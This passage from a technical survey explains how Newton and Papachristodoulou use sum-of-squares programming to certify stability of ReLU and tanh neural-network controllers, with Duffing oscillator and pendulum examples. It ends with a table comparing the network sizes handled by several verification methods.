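Newton and Papachristodoulou combine these constraints with sum-of-squares (SOS) programming. They describe ReLU by its exact relations and tanh by sector and slope constraints, with polynomial multipliers on all of them. They work in continuous time, so they don't need the second copy of the network. V then depends only on the state, because a neuron's output has no derivative at its kink.

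Their method handles polynomial plants directly. They proved global stability with a degree-four V for a Duffing oscillator (a spring with an added cubic force) controlled by a network with two layers of two ReLU neurons. When they bounded the cubic force with a sector instead, they could verify stability only within a radius of 0.2. The discrete-time version of the program became too large to prove global stability.

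They also certified a pendulum controller with five layers of five tanh neurons each, for angles up to 0.3 radians and angular velocities up to 1.4 radians per second. The region of attraction they found was larger than that of an earlier method based on quadratic constraints. Newton and Papachristodoulou report that neither the method of Yin, Seiler and Arcak nor Korda's found a solution for this controller. But a tanh network has no exact polynomial description, so the comparison does not test the main strength of Korda's method.

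The published examples differ widely in size:

| Work | Description of the neurons | V depends on | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korda | exact | state and neuron outputs | 600 ReLU neurons, random weights |
| Newton and Papachristodoulou | exact for ReLU, sectors and slopes for tanh | state | 25 tanh neurons |
| *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) | exact | state and neuron outputs | 12 ReLU neurons |
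| *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) | sectors | state | 2 leaky ReLU neurons |

The 2025 and 2026 examples illustrate new conditions and do not test how large a network the methods can handle. Korda's much larger networks controlled stable plants and needed only a quadratic V, while the 12-neuron network required degree-six polynomials and a local proof. The October 2025 follow-up lists larger networks as future work and suggests solving the semidefinite programs approximately with stochastic gradient descent. An approximate solution would still need an exact check before V could serve as a certificate.
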